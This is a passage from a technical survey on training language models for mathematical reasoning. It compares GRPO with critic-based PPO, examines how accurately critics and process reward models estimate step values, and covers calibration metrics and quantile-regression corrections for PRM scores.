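Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, argue that ordinary GRPO already scores steps whenever answers in a group begin with the same tokens. Suppose four of the eight answers, including both correct ones, open with the same plan, word for word. The policy chose the same tokens after the same prefix in all four, so ∇ log π for these tokens is identical and the four advantages that multiply it add up. Their sum is 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 = 2.31, or 0.58 per answer.

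Scoring the plan directly gives the same 0.58. Half of the answers that contain it are correct, so its Monte Carlo value is 0.50, and (0.50 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 0.58. Sullivan and Koller prove that this holds for every shared prefix, so GRPO has the same training objective as a method that gives each shared stretch of text the average reward of the answers containing it. The proof assumes that the policy updates once per batch, so clipping has no effect, and that the loss averages over all the group's tokens together.

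When a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was trained on mathematics problems, almost every group of its answers contained at least two with the same opening. Only 12 of 6,700 groups of six had no shared prefix, and all 1,100 groups of 36 had one. A single shared first word was enough to count, so these figures are weaker evidence of overlap than they may seem. The shared part of the answers grew as training went on and accuracy levelled off.

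The result correctly describes what GRPO adds up, but it gives the method no new information. Answers must match token for token, so "add the multiples of 4" and "start with the multiples of 4" count as different steps. After two answers diverge, each remaining token reflects only its own answer's result. If only two answers share a prefix, its value is based on two samples, with a standard error of up to 0.35. GRPO also always compares a prefix with the whole group, not with the prefix one step earlier, so even with unlimited samples the false claim would score −0.15 before normalisation, while its true advantage is −0.50.

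Sullivan and Koller also see a flaw in GRPO, because it counts a prefix once for every answer that shares it. If one excellent answer shares its opening with two failures, training can make that opening, and therefore the excellent answer, less likely. Their version, λ-GRPO (its λ is unrelated to PPO's), divides each token's term by the number of answers that share it. The exact policy gradient counts a prefix every time it occurs, so λ-GRPO follows the gradient less closely in exchange for more exploration.

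On five mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was higher with the modified version of GRPO than with ordinary GRPO by 7.4 and 3.5 percentage points in two training set-ups with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 1.6 points higher in one set-up and 0.2 points lower in the other. In the set-up with the 7.4-point gain, ordinary GRPO had made the model less accurate than it was before training, so part of the gain comes from avoiding that loss.

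### Why much of the field dropped critics

*DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for replacing the critic. The critic is a second network about the size of the policy, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. It may also be hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) counts four models that PPO typically holds in memory: the policy, the critic, the reference model and the reward model. PPO doesn't need the reward model if a program checks the answers, or the reference model if the developer turns off the drift penalty. Without those two, the critic is the only large addition to the policy.

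*Back to Basics* (2024) applied RLOO to language models, treating a whole answer as a single action. It argues that PPO is needlessly complicated for a model that has already had extensive training. In its tests, plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, a measure of how often a judge prefers one model's answers, and RLOO also beat PPO throughout. The models were trained to score well on a reward model of human preferences, so the results are weak evidence about long chains of reasoning.

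DeepSeek then trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO and released it in early 2025. Wei and colleagues write that open-source developers have since largely abandoned critics because they take up memory, complicate training and give unreliable values. However, Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open-source project, and VAPO both kept a critic and reported strong results. None of this shows whether developers of closed models use critics.

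### Over 1,200 runs with and without a critic

Comparisons between PPO and GRPO usually use one batch size and a narrow set of tasks. Wei and colleagues, from Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University, varied both in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The two methods shared a training objective but estimated advantages differently.

Their explanation rests on two properties of an estimated gradient. Alignment, c, is the cosine of the angle between the estimate's average direction and the true gradient, so 1 means no error in direction. The noise scale, ν, is the variance of the estimate from a single attempt divided by the squared length of the average estimate. With B attempts per update, the expected cosine between the update and the true gradient is approximately

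c / √( 1 + ν/B )

More attempts shrink the noise term but can't raise the result above c. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, because its critic reduces noise but introduces bias, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 400. With 16 attempts, PPO reaches 0.30 and GRPO 0.20. With 1,024, PPO reaches 0.76 and GRPO 0.85. GRPO overtakes PPO at about 433 attempts.

Wei and colleagues tested this on two simulated control tasks, comparing each method's estimates with a nearly exact gradient computed from about two million attempts. In HalfCheetah, where a robot learns to run, PPO's estimates had lower alignment than GRPO's throughout, but a lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 for attempts of 5 actions to 4,032 for attempts of 200. In Pendulum, where the task is to swing a pole upright, GRPO overtook the PPO version that relied most on its critic at a batch size of 4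 for attempts of 5 actions and 65,536 for attempts of 200. For an untrained Pendulum policy, the noise scale was about 70,000 without a baseline and 10 with GRPO's group average.

The mathematics experiments trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 10,000 problems, with three runs per setting, each using a different random seed. The terminal-agent experiments trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on tasks that call for up to 64 rounds of computer commands. The table gives average test scores in per cent. A lower α means more reliance on the critic.

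| Task | Attempts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
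| Terminal agents | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal agents | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal agents | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO did better than GRPO with small batches on both tasks. In mathematics, GRPO outperformed the α = 0.1 version of PPO at batches of 1,024 attempts or more, and it matched the other two versions, one at 1,024 and the other at 256. On terminal tasks, GRPO matched PPO at 2,048. The longer tasks needed larger batches, which fits the explanation, but the two settings differ in much besides length, and the gradient measurements cover only the control tasks.

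In the control tasks, setting λ to 1 gave almost the same scores as α = 1.5. With λ = 1, the critic supplies only a baseline for each prefix, and the changes in its value from step to step are not used. A critic can therefore help training even if those changes are a poor guide to individual steps.

On terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and 128 attempts per update did about as well as GRPO with 512, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with GRPO's 342. The PPO estimate leaves out about 50 hours spent training the critic beforehand for all the PPO runs. At 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation.

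The terminal results come from one training seed per setting. The published error margins come from repeated tests of the same trained model, so they don't capture variation between training runs, which could account for part of PPO's lead of up to 5.9 points. PPO also made one attempt per task and GRPO made 16, so the smallest batch covered 128 different tasks for PPO but only 8 for GRPO.

Wei and colleagues gave their critics information that the policy did not have. For mathematics, this was the reference answer and a solution, and for terminal tasks, it was the grading tests and the desired final state. The extra information doesn't bias a baseline, because it is independent of the policy's next choice. For mathematics, Wei and colleagues also trained critics without it, and the resulting policies scored within 0.3 points of those trained with the better-informed critics on the test benchmarks.

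The critics differed far more than the policies trained with them. At the last token of an answer, the informed critic's predictions accounted for 97% of the variance in the final reward, compared with 53% for the critic that received only the policy's inputs. The informed critic needs the solution as an input, so it can't score steps on problems without a known solution.

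## How close are a critic's step values to the truth?

Wei and colleagues found that critics of very different accuracy trained almost equally good policies, so PPO's success is weak evidence that its critic's values are accurate. A more direct test compares the critic's predictions with reference values, estimated by Monte Carlo from many continuations.

### PPO's critic against 256 continuations

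Kazemnejad and colleagues ran this test while training DeepSeekMath 7B with PPO on MATH problems. They sampled 256 continuations after each step. They had searched widely for good PPO settings, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the results.

A prediction counted as correct if it came within 0.05 of the reference. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65% at best. Some errors were large. The critic gave high values to some prefixes from which the policy almost never succeeded, and low values to some from which it nearly always did. Noise in the reference explains little of the inaccuracy, because even at a true value of 0.5, where the noise is greatest, a perfect critic would be within 0.05 of the reference about 88% of the time.

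In a second test, which measured only ranking, the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the step with the highest reference value. The critic's accuracy stayed near the 20% expected from guessing for most of training and improved only slightly. Some of the five steps were probably almost equally good, which makes a perfect score unrealistic, but estimates from a few sampled continuations did far better on the same test.

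The critic's errors also grew as a solution went on, even though later prefixes contain more of the work. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic can rely on memorization for early steps because they closely resemble the training data, while later steps vary too much for that.

### How a critic can look well trained

To check that the critic wasn't simply undertrained, Kazemnejad and colleagues computed its *explained variance*, a standard measure of a value network's quality. With v for the reference values, v̂ for the predictions and v̄ for the average reference value, it is

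1 − Σ (v − v̂)² / Σ (v − v̄)²

Perfect predictions score 1, predicting the overall average for every prefix scores 0, and worse predictions score below 0. Their critics scored 0.7 to 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained network.

The two findings are compatible, because explained variance pools prefixes from many problems. Problems differ greatly in difficulty, while neighbouring steps of one solution usually differ little. A critic can therefore score well by recognising which problems are hard. The table gives invented values for two problems:

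| Prefix | True value | Critic's value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problem, start | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Hard problem, after step 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Hard problem, after step 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Easy problem, start | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Easy problem, after step 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Easy problem, after step 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

This critic has an explained variance of 0.92, yet its value estimate falls after every helpful step and rises after every harmful one.

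In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found evidence that real critics mostly learn how difficult the problem is. They held a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy fixed, trained PPO critics on its attempts and tested them on about 5,000 prefixes from 1,000 mathematics problems. On new problems, the better of two critics had an average error of 0.161 against the reference values, compared with 0.164 for using the average reward of the attempts at each problem, as GRPO does. Most of the critic's values were very close to that average reward. Its error was slightly lower, at 0.152, on problems it had trained on.

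Each reference value in this test came from only 20 continuations, which adds noise to every measured error. At a true value of 0.5, even a perfect critic would miss the reference by about 0.09 on average. This noise affects both methods, and it doesn't explain why the critic's values stayed so close to the group average. The result also comes from only one small policy.

Papers compute explained variance in two ways, and the figures aren't comparable. Kazemnejad and colleagues define it against reference values, while others use the final rewards of single attempts. A 0/1 reward depends partly on luck, so no critic can predict it fully. In the table above, a perfect critic would score 1 against the true values but only 0.50 against rewards. The critic that gets every direction wrong would still score 0.46 against rewards.

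The reward-based version suits the critic's job as a baseline. *Le Critique* (2026) explains that when λ is 1, this version measures how much the critic reduces the variance of the advantages. *EVPO* (2026) treats a negative value as a warning that the critic is adding noise. The paper also adds random errors to a good critic and confirms that they harm training.

*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trains models to use tools and credits a stretch of an attempt with the difference between two critic values. The paper reports explained variances of 0.76 and 0.79 on held-out attempts for critics of two sizes, and argues that a high explained variance makes these differences trustworthy. The invented example shows why this doesn't follow. Accurate values do give accurate differences, but a critic can have a high explained variance across many problems even when every difference has the wrong sign.

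### Repairing the critic's training

In 2025, ByteDance researchers proposed two sets of fixes, VC-PPO and VAPO, for using PPO on long reasoning. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes VC-PPO as a response to two faults in how the critic learns.

One source of error is the critic's starting point. A critic usually begins as a copy of the policy or of a reward model with a new output layer. Its first values are poor, and the policy starts learning from them immediately. VC-PPO therefore trains the critic first, with the policy held fixed.

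The other fault is in the critic's training target, which mixes the critic's own predictions at later tokens with the final reward when λ is below 1. In a long answer, the target for early tokens then comes almost entirely from those predictions. VC-PPO sets λ to 1 for the critic, which makes the final reward the target at every token.

Besides tying the policy's λ to answer length, VAPO lets PPO raise a token's probability by up to 28% before clipping, instead of 20%, and adds a loss that trains the policy to reproduce its own correct answers. These last two changes affect the policy directly, so better results with VAPO don't by themselves show that its critic is more accurate.

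Shan and colleagues used the advance training and λ = 1 in their own work but found them insufficient. In their tests on six mathematics benchmarks, three VC-PPO runs averaged 50.9% and three GRPO runs averaged 50.0%. These changes correct the critic's starting values and its targets, but the critic still has to work out which steps affected the outcome from final outcomes alone.

### Nine continuations in place of a critic

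Kazemnejad and colleagues removed the critic. During training, their method, VinePPO, has the current policy continue from each step of an attempt nine times and estimates the step's value from those continuations. Every token in a step gets the same advantage. The policy doesn't train directly on the continuations.

By the same test as before, 70% to 90% of these estimates came within 0.05 of the reference throughout training. Nine continuations can only give multiples of 1/9, and if the true value is 0.5, the closest of these, 4/9 and 5/9, are both more than 0.05 away. Most of the correct estimates must therefore come from prefixes where the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails, which are easy to estimate. But the estimates have no systematic error, and they become more accurate towards the end of a solution, as the result becomes more certain.

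The printed examples show that estimates from nine continuations can catch a real mistake but are noisy. In one problem, f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x, and the model must find g(4). It sets out to compute f(4) instead of the x for which f(x) = 4, and this step gets an advantage of −0.6. In another solution, the model adds 2 to a fraction with denominator 7. A step that writes 2 × 7 as 14 gets −0.3 and the next one gets +0.4, though Kazemnejad and colleagues say that neither step is meaningfully wrong or insightful. With nine continuations at each prefix, the standard error of a difference can reach 0.24, so noise could account for much of both numbers. A person looking at one step can't average this noise out as training does.

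Sampling also costs time. The table compares one training update on MATH:

| Policy | PPO | VinePPO | Time VinePPO needed to match PPO's best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath, 1.1 billion parameters | 80 seconds | 380 seconds | About a third of PPO's |
| DeepSeekMath, 7 billion parameters | 312 seconds | 583 seconds | About two thirds of PPO's |

VinePPO's updates were slower than PPO's, but it needed 9 times fewer with the smaller policy and 2.8 times fewer with the larger one. It also saved the 112 gigabytes of memory that PPO's critic requires for a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose as the number of continuations increased from one to three to nine.

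These solutions were at most 1,024 tokens long. A solution twice as long has about twice as many steps, and each continuation is also about twice as long, so the computation needed for sampling grows roughly with the square of the length. For answers averaging 2,048 tokens, Shan and colleagues estimate that VinePPO would need 4.3 times as much computation per update as PPO, even with only four continuations per step.

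Chen and colleagues estimate step values with less compute by using attempts that the policy has already made. Their method Numca groups attempts that have reached the same numbers, even in different wording, and averages their rewards. In the running example, Numca would group an attempt that has found 24, 16 and 8 with others that have found the same numbers. On problems with numerical answers, Numca's average error was 0.136, compared with 0.164 for GRPO. On science questions, where numbers are rarer, its error of 0.217 was no better than GRPO's 0.215. A second method, Hista, compares attempts by the policy's internal states instead, so it doesn't depend on numbers.

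### Does the critic know whether a step helped?

When judging a step, whether the value rises or falls matters more than the exact value. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a PPO critic gets this direction right. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems and examined five stages of training. At each stage, the policy wrote 512 solutions to 64 problems. They sampled 128 continuations from each of nine points in every solution, from 10% to 90% of its length. They then compared the change in the critic's values between neighbouring points with the change estimated from the continuations.

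The signs agreed 50.34% of the time at the first stage and 45.91% at the last, compared with 50% expected by chance. In one printed solution, the model wrongly gives x = 0 as the only root of an equation. The sampled value drops by 0.992, but the critic's value rises by 0.036.

Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the design of the critic, which predicts each prefix's value separately and has no built-in notion of how one value follows from the last. Their alternative starts from Bayes' rule. Let V be the value before a step. Let p₁ be the probability of the step among attempts that will succeed from this prefix, and p₀ its probability among attempts that will fail. The value after the step is then

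V′ = V × p₁ / ( V × p₁ + (1 − V) × p₀ )

The numerator is the probability that the policy takes the step and succeeds, and the denominator is the probability that it takes the step at all. The probability of failure after the step, 1 − V′, has the same denominator, with (1 − V) × p₀ on top. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of success:

V′ / (1 − V′) = V / (1 − V) × p₁ / p₀

In logarithms, each step adds log(p₁/p₀) to the log-odds of success.

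In the running example, the value after the sound plan is 0.60, so the odds of success are 1.5. The policy takes the false overlap next with probability 0.375 and then succeeds 10% of the time. The false overlap therefore has probability 0.375 × 0.10 / 0.60 = 0.0625 among attempts that succeed and 0.375 × 0.90 / 0.40 = 0.844 among attempts that fail. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.074, so the new odds are 1.5 × 0.074 = 0.111, which is a value of 0.10. The step lowers the log-odds by 2.60, from 0.41 to −2.20.

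The critic in TPPO outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the total from log-odds to a probability. It trains only on final outcomes, with cross-entropy loss, and needs no extra samples. The identity behind this sum holds for true values under a fixed policy, but it doesn't ensure that the learned numbers are right. Any sequence of probabilities can be written as a running sum of log-odds, so the design doesn't rule out any errors. At most, it makes good values easier to learn.

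To isolate the effect of the design, Wang and colleagues held the policy fixed and trained three critics on its attempts:

| Critic | Agreement on all nonzero changes | Agreement on changes above one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| Standard, cross-entropy | 50.7% | 51.1% |
| TPPO, cross-entropy | 52.7% | 53.9% |

The new critic is better, and its margin of error excludes 50%, but it still gets the direction wrong in nearly half the cases.

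### How much of the disagreement is noise?

With 128 continuations at each point, the standard error of a sampled change is at most about 0.06, so the sampled sign is unreliable when the true change is small. If the reference has the wrong sign in a share e of cases, independently of the critic, a critic that is truly right in a share a of cases will agree with it in

a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

Noise in the reference can't explain why TPPO agrees with it only 53.9% of the time. Even if the reference were wrong a quarter of the time, which would be a lot for changes above one standard error, a critic that was right 80% of the time would still agree with it 65% of the time. At that error rate, TPPO's 53.9% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 58%.

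Noise of this kind pulls agreement towards 50% but never below it, so something else must explain the PPO critic's 45.91%. Chance may contribute. At the last stage, 1,991 of the 4,096 intervals had a nonzero sampled change. If these were independent, the standard error would be about one percentage point, but it is probably larger because each solution supplies up to eight of them and all come from the same 64 problems. The safest reading is that the critic's values did not usefully predict the direction of change.

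The measure also counts a drop of 0.03 and a drop of 0.9 equally. If disastrous steps were rare, a critic that caught most of them and guessed on all other steps could score close to 50%. Wang and colleagues filter changes by their size relative to the noise, which removes the least certain ones. But they don't report agreement for large drops alone, the figure that would matter most to someone looking for the step that ruined a solution.

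### Better training without accurate steps

With a 4-billion-parameter policy, TPPO averaged 41.6% accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.6% for PPO. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, TPPO averaged 45.9% and PPO 37.5%. These gains of 7.0 and 8.4 percentage points are large compared with the two or three points gained in the direction test. VAPO scored 32.0% and 37.6% in the same comparison, though Wang and colleagues ran VAPO themselves, with answers of at most 8,192 tokens.

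λ was 1 in these runs, so the critic served only as a baseline, and the overall level of its values mattered more than their changes from step to step. On test problems, TPPO's values were closer to the reference than PPO's at every point in the solution. TPPO's training was also steadier, with smaller updates to the policy. The loss function accounts for some of the gain, since a standard PPO critic trained with cross-entropy did better than one trained with squared error, though not as well as TPPO.

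Wang and colleagues also report that TPPO's *advantages* had the right sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's over the last four stages. This is weak evidence about the critic's accuracy. TPPO's values always lie between 0 and 1, so the reward minus the value is positive after every success and negative after every failure, whatever the critic predicts. The reference advantage has the same sign unless all the continuations end the same way as the original attempt. A standard critic can output values below 0 or above 1, so its advantages can have the wrong sign where TPPO's can't.

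### Critics that reason before they answer

Shan and colleagues tested whether a larger critic would solve the problem. They used Qwen3-8B-Base as a fixed policy and trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its values, using ten random seeds for each size. They tuned the training for every size and tested the critics on 14,190 prefixes. Average errors were similar across sizes, and the results at each size varied sharply with the seed.

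Their explanation comes from complexity theory. A network that outputs a value in one pass performs a fixed number of computations in sequence, however hard the problem is. Such networks can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ excludes some problems in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in reasonable time. Earlier work constructed decision problems whose values are as hard to compute as anything in P. If the theorists are right, no one-pass critic of any size can represent those values in general, but a model that writes out its reasoning can.

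The argument concerns exact, optimal values in specially constructed problems. A PPO critic only has to approximate one policy's average success, and nobody has shown that solutions to mathematics problems are hard in this way. The theory also allows the written reasoning to grow with the problem, whereas the critics in these experiments could write at most 1,024 tokens. Wei and colleagues' one-pass critic predicted outcomes very well once it had the reference solution. Much of a critic's difficulty may therefore be the more ordinary one of working out the answer.

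GenAC, the method Shan and colleagues propose, uses a language model that writes about 300 tokens of analysis and then gives a whole number from 0 to 10, which stands for a value from 0 to 1. Its training reward is

1 − (r − v̂)²

where r is the final result of the attempt and v̂ the predicted value. This rewards honest probabilities. If the policy succeeds from a prefix 60% of the time, answering 6 earns 0.76 on average and answering 10 earns 0.60. The prompt also describes the policy, giving its size and its recent average success rate.

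This description addresses the fact that a value depends on who continues the text. GPT-5, a far stronger model than the critics, illustrates the difficulty. Shan and colleagues compared mean squared errors with and without the description:

| Critic | With description | Without description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted only | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, prompted only | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on GPT-5's analyses | 0.137 | 0.164 |
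| The same, then trained on outcomes | 0.051 | 0.058 |

A mean squared error of 0.164 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.40. GPT-5 may well be able to identify a wrong step, but it also has to estimate how often the policy, an 8-billion-parameter model, would recover from it. Providing two facts about the policy reduced the error somewhat, and training on the policy's actual results reduced it much more.

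Unlike the one-pass critics, those that reasoned first became more accurate with size and varied little between seeds, although they too learned only from final outcomes. They were also better at choosing the best of several possible next steps:

| Number of possible steps | Guessing | One-pass critic | GenAC critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

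The one-pass critic does better here than PPO's critic did in VinePPO's tests, but the policies, problems and methods of splitting steps differ. Neither critic is dependable for a single choice. The remaining errors in value are also large. In a second test, on problems like those in training, GenAC's mean squared error was 0.053, compared with 0.067 for a one-pass critic. GenAC's typical error was therefore about 0.23. The reference values came from 16 continuations, and removing the most that their noise could contribute still leaves a typical error of about 0.19.

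The effect on the trained policy was modest. GenAC averaged 51.9% on the six benchmarks in a single run, compared with 51.2% for the best of the three VC-PPO runs, and its lead came mainly from two small competition sets. Each update took about 2.1 times as much computation as PPO's. TPPO shows the opposite pattern, with a small improvement in judging steps and a large one in the policy's accuracy. The experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but together they give little reason to infer how accurate a critic's step values are from the quality of the policy it trains.

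## Can a step score be read as a probability of success?

A PRM's score of 0.8 for a step may not mean that the attempt has an 80% chance of success. Most search methods work either way, because they only compare scores with one another. But a person judging a single step may have no other score to compare it with, so it matters to them whether 0.8 means 80%.

A scorer is *calibrated* if its scores match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the prefixes it scores at 0.8 should lead to a correct answer. Calibration is measured over many prefixes, so one success or failure can't show whether a score of 0.8 was right.

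### Measuring calibration

Suppose a scorer rates one prefix from each of ten problems, and the policy then finishes each solution once. Eight of the prefixes score 0.5, and two of these succeed. The other two score 0.9, and both succeed.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the step score and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A lower Brier score is better. Each of the eight prefixes contributes 0.25 and each of the other two contributes 0.01, so the Brier score is 2.02 / 10 = 0.202.

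*Expected calibration error* (ECE) first sorts the cases into bins of similar scores. In each bin it takes the gap between the average score and the share of successes, and it then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases:

ECE = 0.8 × |0.5 − 0.25| + 0.2 × |0.9 − 1| = 0.22

A variant, *average calibration error* (ACE), gives every bin the same weight. Here it is (0.25 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.175.

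The table compares this scorer with two others on the same ten prefixes:

| Scorer | Score for the eight (2 succeed) | Score for the two (2 succeed) | ECE | ACE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.175 | 0.202 |
| Corrected | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.150 |
| Always the average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |

The last scorer gives every prefix the overall success rate, 4 out of 10. All its cases fall into one bin, where the average score equals the share of successes, so its ECE is 0. The original scorer has a much worse ECE, but it separates promising prefixes from doubtful ones, which the last scorer can't do because it gives every prefix the same score.

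The Brier score ranks the three sensibly, but it is hard to interpret alone. Even a perfect estimate of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 against single outcomes, so the score needs a baseline, such as the score from always predicting the average success rate.

### How far off the scores are

Park and colleagues measured how well PRM scores predict success. They had six language models solve the 500 MATH problems in MATH500 and the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a harder American competition. The same model then wrote several continuations from each prefix of its solutions. They used the share that succeeded as the reference for the PRM scores. The main PRM was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, by Zhang and colleagues.

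The table gives each model's single-attempt success rate and the PRM's ECE before and after a correction that Park and colleagues developed. The two "R1" models learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model writing the solutions | MATH500 success | ECE before | ECE after | AIME success | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.6% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.004 |
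| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6% | 0.24 | 0.15 | 2.7% | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 69.7% | 0.16 | 0.14 | 9.3% | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.9% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 8.9% | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 67.3% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 7.8% | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 75.6% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 14.1% | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The uncorrected scores were mostly too high. For R1-Qwen 7B on AIME, the Brier score was 0.414, and overestimates accounted for 0.402 of it. The PRM's input doesn't identify the model that will continue the solution, so the PRM can't give a lower score when that model is weak.

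Part of this error arises because Zhang and colleagues trained the PRM to judge whether steps are correct, not how likely they are to lead to a correct answer. A correct step on a hard problem can still have a low chance of success.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested the same PRM on ProcessBench against human judgements of whether steps are correct. After they adjusted its scores using 100 labelled solutions, its ECE was only 0.012. Those solutions came from the same benchmark, so the test was easier than one on a new kind of problem. Still, the PRM's scores seem much closer to the probability that a step is correct than to the probability that the attempt will succeed.

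A well-calibrated PRM can also rank solutions poorly. Park and colleagues found that another PRM, ReasonEval-7B, was already fairly well calibrated before any correction. But when it chose the best of 64 solutions by R1-Qwen 7B on MATH500, accuracy was 62.8%, below the 75.6% from single attempts. The poorly calibrated Qwen PRM raised accuracy to 86.4% on the same task.

### Correcting the scores with quantile regression

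The simplest corrections apply one rule to every score, for example lowering each 0.9 to 0.7. Park and colleagues tried three such methods, and all did poorly on AIME. A rule that suits MATH problems makes the same adjustment on AIME, where a score of 0.9 may need a much larger one.

Their own method retrains a small part of the PRM so that its predictions can depend on the problem and the step's position. For each of the six models, they collected eight solutions to each of 500 MATH training problems and sampled eight continuations from every prefix. They then trained the PRM to predict three *quantiles* of the success rate. The success rate falls below the 10% quantile, for example, in about one in ten similar cases.

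For the quantile β, a prediction r and an observed success rate p, the loss is

β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p)

With β = 0.1, a prediction r that is 0.2 too high has a loss of 0.18, and one that is 0.2 too low has a loss of 0.02. Because overestimates are penalized nine times as heavily, the best prediction is a low one. Raising r slightly increases the loss by 1 − β per unit in every case where the target p is below r, and reduces it by β per unit where p is above r. These effects balance when p falls below r in a fraction β of cases, so the best r is the β-quantile of p.

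The PRM gives a median estimate with a lower and an upper bound. These bounds also reflect noise in the training data. Suppose the policy's true success rate is 50% from every prefix in a group. If each rate is estimated from eight continuations, the 10% and 90% quantiles of the estimates are 0.25 and 0.75. A wide interval can therefore mean that the PRM can't distinguish good prefixes from bad ones, or only that each success rate came from a small sample.

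### How much the correction achieves

The correction reduced ECE in all twelve comparisons, even though its training data contained no AIME problems. For R1-Qwen 7B on AIME, ECE fell from 0.51 to 0.07. These figures use the median estimate, so they don't test whether the bounds hold as often as they should.

Low prediction error on AIME is easy to achieve when a model rarely succeeds. Llama 3.2 1B succeeds in 0.4% of attempts, so always predicting 0.4% would give a Brier score of at most about 0.004. The corrected PRM scored 0.003. The PRM's very low ECE for Llama 3.2 1B mainly shows that it learned to expect failure. For R1-Qwen 7B, always predicting the average success rate could give a Brier score as high as 0.12, and the corrected PRM scored 0.07. Park and colleagues don't report the score of a constant prediction, so the PRM's advantage over one is unknown.

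The results are less favourable on ACE. After correction, ACE on AIME fell for every model but remained between 0.13 and 0.40, which suggests large errors in bins with few cases. On MATH500, it rose for two models, from 0.098 to 0.123 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.110 to 0.113 for R1-Qwen 7B. These increases are uncertain because the published ACE and ECE before correction are identical for all six models on MATH500, which would be unlikely if the bins held different numbers of cases.

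Each correction is also specific to the model that wrote the training solutions. A developer who replaces that model has to sample new continuations and fit the correction again.

### Deciding how many attempts to make

A calibrated probability can tell a developer how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. To have at least one success with probability C, the number of attempts must be at least

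N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

In the running example, the policy starts with a 25% chance of success, so it needs 17 attempts for a 99% chance of at least one right answer. It needs 6 attempts from the sound plan, where its chance of success is 60%, and 44 from the false claim about multiples of 24, where its chance is 10%. If the PRM wrongly scored the false claim at 0.95, the formula would give only 2 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeded would be 19%.

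Park and colleagues used this formula to choose the number of attempts for each problem, up to 64. They set C to 0.99 and used the lower bound for p. With uncorrected scores, the method made about one attempt per problem on MATH500, so accuracy was no better than with a single attempt. With corrected scores, it used between 23% and 64% of the full budget, and accuracy was 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points lower than with 64 attempts on every problem. For R1-Qwen 7B, it used 31% of the budget and accuracy fell from 86.4% to 85.7%.

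On AIME, the method used at least 91% of the budget for every model, so it saved little. A lower bound under about 0.07 requires more than 64 attempts, so the method makes the most attempts on the problems that the model is least likely to solve. Park and colleagues note that a system could instead pass such a problem to a stronger model or answer "I don't know".

The number of attempts depends on the score before the first step, so this experiment tests how well the PRM estimates a problem's difficulty. A second experiment used the scores of partial solutions to adjust the width of a beam search. On MATH500, one version used 33% to 90% of the usual number of generations. Accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.2 points for four models and rose by 1.8 and 13.0 points for the two R1 models. Each result comes from a single run.

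The formula guarantees only that the samples are likely to include a right answer. The PRM is still needed to select that answer, and Park and colleagues kept the uncorrected scores for that selection.

### Predicting a score's reliability

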